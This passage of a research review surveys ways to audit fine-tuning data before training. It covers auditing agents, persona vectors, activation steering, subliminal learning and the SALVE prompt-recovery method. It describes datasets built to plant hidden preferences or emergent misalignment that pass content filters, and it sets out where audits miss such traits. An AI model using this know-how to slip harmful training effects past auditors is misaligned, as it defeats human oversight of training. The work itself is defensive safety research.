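A language model can read far more of a dataset than a person can, and can follow up on what it finds. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4 audit 13 fine-tuned models, eight of them harmful. Content filters had passed every training example for the harmful models. The auditor could view examples one at a time, question the model before and after training, and run a safety test. It could also request a summary of the whole dataset, for which other models summarised the data in chunks and then summarised those summaries. The auditor then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

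There were 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. An AUC of 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

| What the auditor could use | AUC | Harmful cases detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0.563 | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 0.761 | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 0.849 | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% | 40.4% |
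| Training examples, questions and summary | 0.833 | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Everything except running code | 0.811 | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 0.811 | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the examples was the most useful single tool, ahead of testing the trained model directly. The summary helped most when false alarms had to be rare, more than doubling the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the dataset alone, however, the auditor had trouble with two kinds of data that simple counts also miss: number sequences from a misaligned teacher, and a dataset with only 1% harmful examples. Summarizing every chunk can help with the second kind, because sampling can miss a rare subset, but a summary can't describe a trait that no reader can see.

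The detection rates in the 1% false-alarm column are unstable because they are based on 100 audits of five harmless models, so a single high score changes the false-alarm rate by one percentage point. This probably explains why adding the ability to run code raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at 1% false alarms but hardly changed it at 5%.

Even with the best result, many of the flags would be false alarms if harmful datasets were rare. Suppose a company audits 1,000 datasets, ten of which are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about six harmful datasets and ten harmless ones. The flags would still help the company choose which datasets to test with a trial training run.

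Egler and colleagues asked whether a fine-tuned model was harmful at all. Forecasting a particular trait before training is harder. Chen and colleagues gave 17 leading models 100 examples from each dataset, a description of the model to be trained and a definition of the failure mode, then asked for the probability that the failure would emerge. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of 0.653, and the worst scored about 0.48. On a set balanced between outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol (48.8% correct) and Claude Fable 5 (51.0%) performed at about chance.

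This seems to conflict with GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the Transluce datasets, but the task there was different. The model knew that each dataset had a side effect and had to choose which one. In this test, the model had to judge whether the failure mode would emerge at all, which it had in only 22% of the test cases.

Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by breaking the task into steps. GPT-5 first explored the whole 1,000-example dataset with search and sampling tools and wrote a report of at most 200 words on any faults it found. Another model read the report and scored how consistently the data pushed toward each failure mode. A logistic regression then combined four numbers:

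- how often this failure mode had emerged in earlier training runs
- the dataset's score for this failure mode
- the dataset's highest score for any failure mode
- how often the untrained model already showed the failure

The regression had an AUC of 0.801 on datasets and stronger models that were not used to fit it. Its accuracy on the balanced set was 69.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.785 when given the same four numbers, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the numbers themselves.

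The regression relied heavily on a dataset's highest score for any failure mode and on how often each failure had occurred in earlier runs. The highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged after training. Once the regression included that score, a higher score for the specific failure mode slightly lowered the forecast, but the two scores were so closely correlated (0.97) that their separate weights mean little. A reader could therefore recognise that a dataset was generally bad, but was much less able to tell which bad behaviour would follow. Much of that information came from the earlier runs, not from the text under review. An auditor who forecasts side effects would benefit from keeping a record of which traits changed after past training runs, and that record may be more useful than another reading of the data.

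The method has so far worked only when the text contained something for readers to find. The datasets written to show a fault show it openly, for instance by praising bad business plans or inventing medical statistics, so they don't test whether a reader can anticipate an effect like that of the bird names. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, models trained on the remainder usually chose fewer misaligned answers. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, however, misalignment rose by 0.09 with this filtering and by 0.13 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

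## Do measures that use the model to be trained predict better?

A statistic computed only from text gives the same forecast for every model, although the same data can change two models in different ways. An auditor who has the model to be trained can run the data through it and record its activations, which depend on both the text and the model. The weights stay fixed, so this usually takes much less compute than training. It requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

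### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

A trait such as sycophancy often has its own direction in a model's activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a method for finding that direction from a short description of the trait. A program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the model's average activation during its responses to the first set minus the average during its responses to the second.

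Researchers check the vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model answers questions. The model flattered users when they added the sycophancy vector and made up information when they added the hallucination vector.

The projection difference uses this vector to compare a dataset's responses with the ones the untrained model would have given:

projection difference = average of [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v / ‖v‖

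Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the dataset's response, and yᵢ′ is the model's own response to the same prompt. The function a gives the average activation over a response, and v is the persona vector.

Suppose the company makes a vector for caution. Its new advice answers average 3.0 along this direction, its old answers average 2.3, and the model's own answers to the same questions average 2.2. The projection differences are 0.8 for the new answers and 0.1 for the old ones, so the new answers should make this model more cautious than the old ones would. A model that was already very cautious might have a difference near zero on the same data, and SFT would then change its caution little. The projection difference has no natural unit, so an auditor would need results from earlier training runs to convert 0.8 into a rate of cautious answers.

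Anthropic tested the measure on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets designed to induce bad traits. Some datasets contained nothing worse than wrong answers to mathematics problems, but training on them made the models malicious as well as inaccurate. The projection difference predicted well which traits each dataset would induce.

Projection difference also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest typically showed less. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly displayed the trait. The samples that the filter missed included requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions,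 which encouraged hallucination.

Generating the model's own answers takes the most computation. For the company's dataset, the model would have to answer 20,000 questions and then process 40,000 responses, although a random sample would probably be enough to estimate the average.

### Adding the data's average activation to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to read a forecast directly from the model's behaviour. They run each training example through the untrained model and record the activation at the last token in every layer. They average these activations over the dataset, then add the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

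new activation = original activation + α × average activation of the data

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the model names pandas as its favourite animal more often with the addition than without it, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect.

The main test used four datasets that looked harmless, such as number sequences from a model with an instruction to love pandas. These are the shares of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the target:

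| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both scored zero on all four datasets, even though the judge's instructions explained subliminal learning. This comparison is less informative than it looks because people and language models had already screened the data for keywords and related meanings, so a similar search was bound to find very little.

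The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close, but the choice of α makes them hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe as the strongest expression of the trait before the output became incoherent. Since an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best result can hardly be lower than the starting rate, so the method couldn't have predicted the fall in the preference for New York. Predicting an increase every time, without looking at the data, would also have given the right direction in three of the four cases.

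The New York result also shows why a forecast needs a neutral dataset for comparison. After training on neutral data, the preference for New York fell even further, to 0.8%. Something other than the hidden preference must have caused most of the fall, and the biased data may have slightly favoured New York. The method distinguished biased from neutral data on all four targets, since its predicted changes for the neutral data stayed below a threshold the researchers had set.

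For Reagan, the method predicted an increase of 13 points, and the actual increase was 89. Raising the strength α to 3 didn't help, because the model began to produce nonsense and the rate fell. More data didn't help either. At a strength of 1, the prediction was 15.6% from four examples and 16.6% from 256. A few examples are therefore enough to estimate the average, but the average predicts the size of a change poorly. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the prediction for pandas was 23.2%, and the actual result was 63.4%.

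Wang and colleagues also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around its safety training. The rate was 40.75% before training and rose after training on each of four datasets, as predicted. But the method predicted the largest rise, to 52.1%, for ordinary instructions that didn't mention safety, and these raised the rate only to 44.85%. Secure code raised it most, to 47.85%.

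A test with negative strengths casts doubt on one of the four forecasts. For instructions that discussed safety, adding the data's average activation at a strength of 2 raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, while subtracting it raised the rate to 48.0%. If moving away from the data has the same effect as moving toward it, the rise is weak evidence of what training on the data would do. For the instructions without safety topics, only adding the average raised the rate. Auditors who use this method should test both adding and subtracting the average.

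The method took 7 to 8 minutes for Qwen3-14B, while training took 28 to 42 minutes. For Gemma-3-12b-it, the method took 11 to 12 minutes, while training took about one and a half to two hours. With datasets this small, an auditor who can wait two hours would do better to train the model and measure the result. Saving time would matter much more for a dataset with millions of examples. But Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones, as they would be in most large datasets.

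### When steering imitates training

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a reason why adding a direction to a model can have the same effect as training it. They studied number sequences generated by a teacher model with an instruction such as "You love cats." They found the direction by subtracting the model's average activation under a neutral instruction from its average under the cat instruction. Training a student model on the teacher's numbers shifted its activations in nearly the same direction. When they reset the student's activations along the direction it had learned, more than half of the learned preference disappeared.

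The subtraction removes whatever the activations have in common regardless of the preference. Wang and colleagues' average includes these shared features, such as the fact that every example is a list of numbers. This may be one reason their forecasts were weak.

Blank and colleagues then tested whether steering the untrained model predicts which preferences a student will pick up. Across 16 animals, the rank correlation was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering had no effect for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and students didn't learn to prefer them either. Steering did work for peacocks, and the student learned that preference after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

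An auditor needs the teacher's system prompt to run this test. That prompt already shows that the teacher loved peacocks, but the test also estimates whether the student will pick up the preference.

A measure also has to use the right model. Steering a model with its own vector for a trait made number sequences from the same model easier to predict. Steering OLMo 3 in this way made Qwen's sequences for the same trait harder to predict. A vector from one model may therefore be useless, or even misleading, for finding hidden traits in another model's data.

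### Text embeddings compared with activations

The largest direct comparison of text and activation measures concerns values such as honesty. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on the other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four base models on 49 of them, by SFT and by DPO. They then gave each model situations in which two values would lead to different actions.

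If a model follows a value in a share a of these situations before training and a′ afterwards, the effect of training is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

To predict these effects before training, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a list of numbers and calculated the similarity between every two values. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen the values most similar to it. Similarities between embeddings of the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. No similarity measure could exceed about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness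 affects honesty.

Part of the advantage came from examples of behaviour, which the activation methods had and the description embeddings lacked. Ordinary text embeddings of responses that followed or violated each value did better than the description embeddings but significantly worse than the activation methods. The fair comparison is between the response embeddings and activations, because an auditor always has examples of behaviour in the dataset itself.

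The exact model seems to matter less for broad values than for number sequences. Liu and colleagues used each base model's activations to calculate how similar the values were to one another, and the results correlated at 0.84 on average between models. For broad values, an auditor could perhaps use an open model in place of one whose activations aren't available.

These predictions came from general examples of each value. Researchers have also tried to predict value changes from actual training sets, including the SFT and preference data for Olmo 3 7B. For each dataset, they ranked about 265 values by how much they expected each to strengthen. They made separate rankings from text embeddings, activations and gradients (here, the changes in activations that training would favour), and compared each ranking with the values of the trained model.

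All three measures were usually better than chance, but none was always best. Text embeddings tended to do better for SFT data and activations for preference data. Activations also did better on a dataset of buggy code. Training on it weakened some of the model's safety-related values. The embeddings represented only harmless programming questions and missed this change, while the activations predicted it moderately well. A random 1% of each dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the whole, so this kind of audit can take very little compute.

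The rankings may be less impressive than they seem, because many values rise and fall with a model's willingness to refuse. A method that detected only whether refusals would become more common could get much of the order right. Some forecasts were also wrong. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the measures predicted a safer model. The trained model became less safe, probably because even the chosen responses were less safe than those it would have written itself. Comparing the data with the model's own answers, as the projection difference does, would have revealed this risk. The researchers considered their results inconclusive overall.

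### Where harmful answers will appear

A model trained on harmful data in one subject gives harmful answers to some unrelated questions but not others. Li and colleagues argue that the model's activations before this training can predict which questions will get harmful answers.

They average the untrained model's activations at the last token of each training prompt. The distance from the training data to a test question is 1 minus the cosine between this average and the activation at the question's last token. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset on 822 questions from Chatbot Arena that can plausibly receive a harmful answer. The nearer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models' answers before training, so the questions nearest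 the data weren't simply ones that already drew harmful answers.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well the distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the random variation. They also report the result from the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets, all of which contain advice, the nearest questions were also the most open-ended, so open-endedness may explain part of the effect.

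A bigger limitation for an audit is that the distance depends only on the prompts. If the company had two datasets with the same 20,000 questions, one with safe answers and one with dangerous answers, every test question would be equally far from both. The method can therefore suggest which questions to test after training on suspicious data, but it can't show whether the data is harmful.

Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, or rewording it, sometimes changed how harmful the answer was. The distance also hardly predicted these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the trained model's harmfulness scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires a trained model, so this method can't replace a training run.

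Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar relationship when they used an untrained model's activations on test questions to predict how harmless or well aligned the trained model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation on questions left out of the fit, but, again, the fit required scores from a trained model. They also point out that the untrained model can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the same questions differed between harmful datasets.

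Li and colleagues' results also raise a problem for persona vectors. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different harmful datasets. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. An auditor who checks a dataset against only one "misalignment" vector could miss data that causes misalignment along a different direction.

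### Using one training run to predict further changes

An activation measure depends on the data and the model, but most such measures take no account of how the developer will train. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show that the training method can matter a good deal. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

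Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions is then predicted to give them to about 56% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate is 50%, the predicted home-repair rate is about 31%.

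For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth's results with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. The lower figure is partly due to exceptions such as OLMo 3, whose unsafe sports advice spread to medical questions much less than the other models' did.

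Which layers the developer trains can change the line itself. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repair, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Training the last layers spreads the unsafe behaviour less, but a forecast based only on the data's average activation in the untrained model would be the same in both cases, because that average is the same. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

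Unlike the others, this method needs a training run, and it doesn't predict how strongly the model will learn the trait in the first place. But once an auditor has fitted the line on a few small models, they can measure the trait in a new model on the subject of its training data and get a reasonable forecast for other subjects.

### Traits that nobody thought to test

Nearly all of these methods require the auditor to name the trait first. A persona vector starts from a description of the trait, and Wang and colleagues would have missed the preference for pandas if they hadn't asked about animals. Ranking hundreds of values at once widens the search, but a list of values wouldn't include a preference for pandas. For the company, a vector for caution is useful only if someone already suspects that the answers are too cautious.

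Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, avoid this requirement by searching for a system prompt that would explain the data. Suppose a model with system prompt s* wrote all the responses. If an auditor gives the same model another prompt, s, and measures how poorly it predicts those responses, then on average

loss(s) = constant + KL(responses under s* ‖ responses under s)

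The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) can't be negative and is zero when s is the original prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower KL. In principle, one can therefore identify the original prompt from the data, even if the responses contain only numbers.

Trying every possible text to find that prompt would be impossible, so the paper's method, SALVE, first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers. It trains them so that the model predicts the data well, while keeping the model's weights fixed. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into words. Because the answers are unreliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict a sample of 256 training examples.

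Hu and colleagues tested this on number sequences that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated when instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the text SALVE recovered named the right animal. For the cat data, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to put trained numbers into words succeeded in 7 runs, and seven other methods succeeded in none. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after reading examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts.

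SALVE also named the trait in some datasets that didn't pass it on to a student under the usual training method. These results would be false alarms if used to forecast the outcome of that training. But when the researchers changed the training method, some models that had shown no sign of subliminal learning began to pick up the trait. SALVE therefore detects traits that a student could learn from a dataset, though it may not learn them in a particular training run.

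The method still worked when the researchers mixed the number sequences with unrelated data, as long as the mixture changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when they steered the teacher instead of prompting it. It also recovered a prompt from a subset of real preference data that the researchers had selected for agreement with that prompt.

Each of these datasets had a single hidden influence, whereas real post-training data usually comes from many sources. The proof also assumes that the auditor uses the same model that wrote the data. For the company's answers, SALVE might return only "You are a helpful adviser", which is accurate but doesn't help the auditor. Running SALVE separately on the old and new answers to the same questions would be more informative. If an instruction appeared only for the new answers, such as advice to avoid risk, the auditor would have a trait to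 measure.
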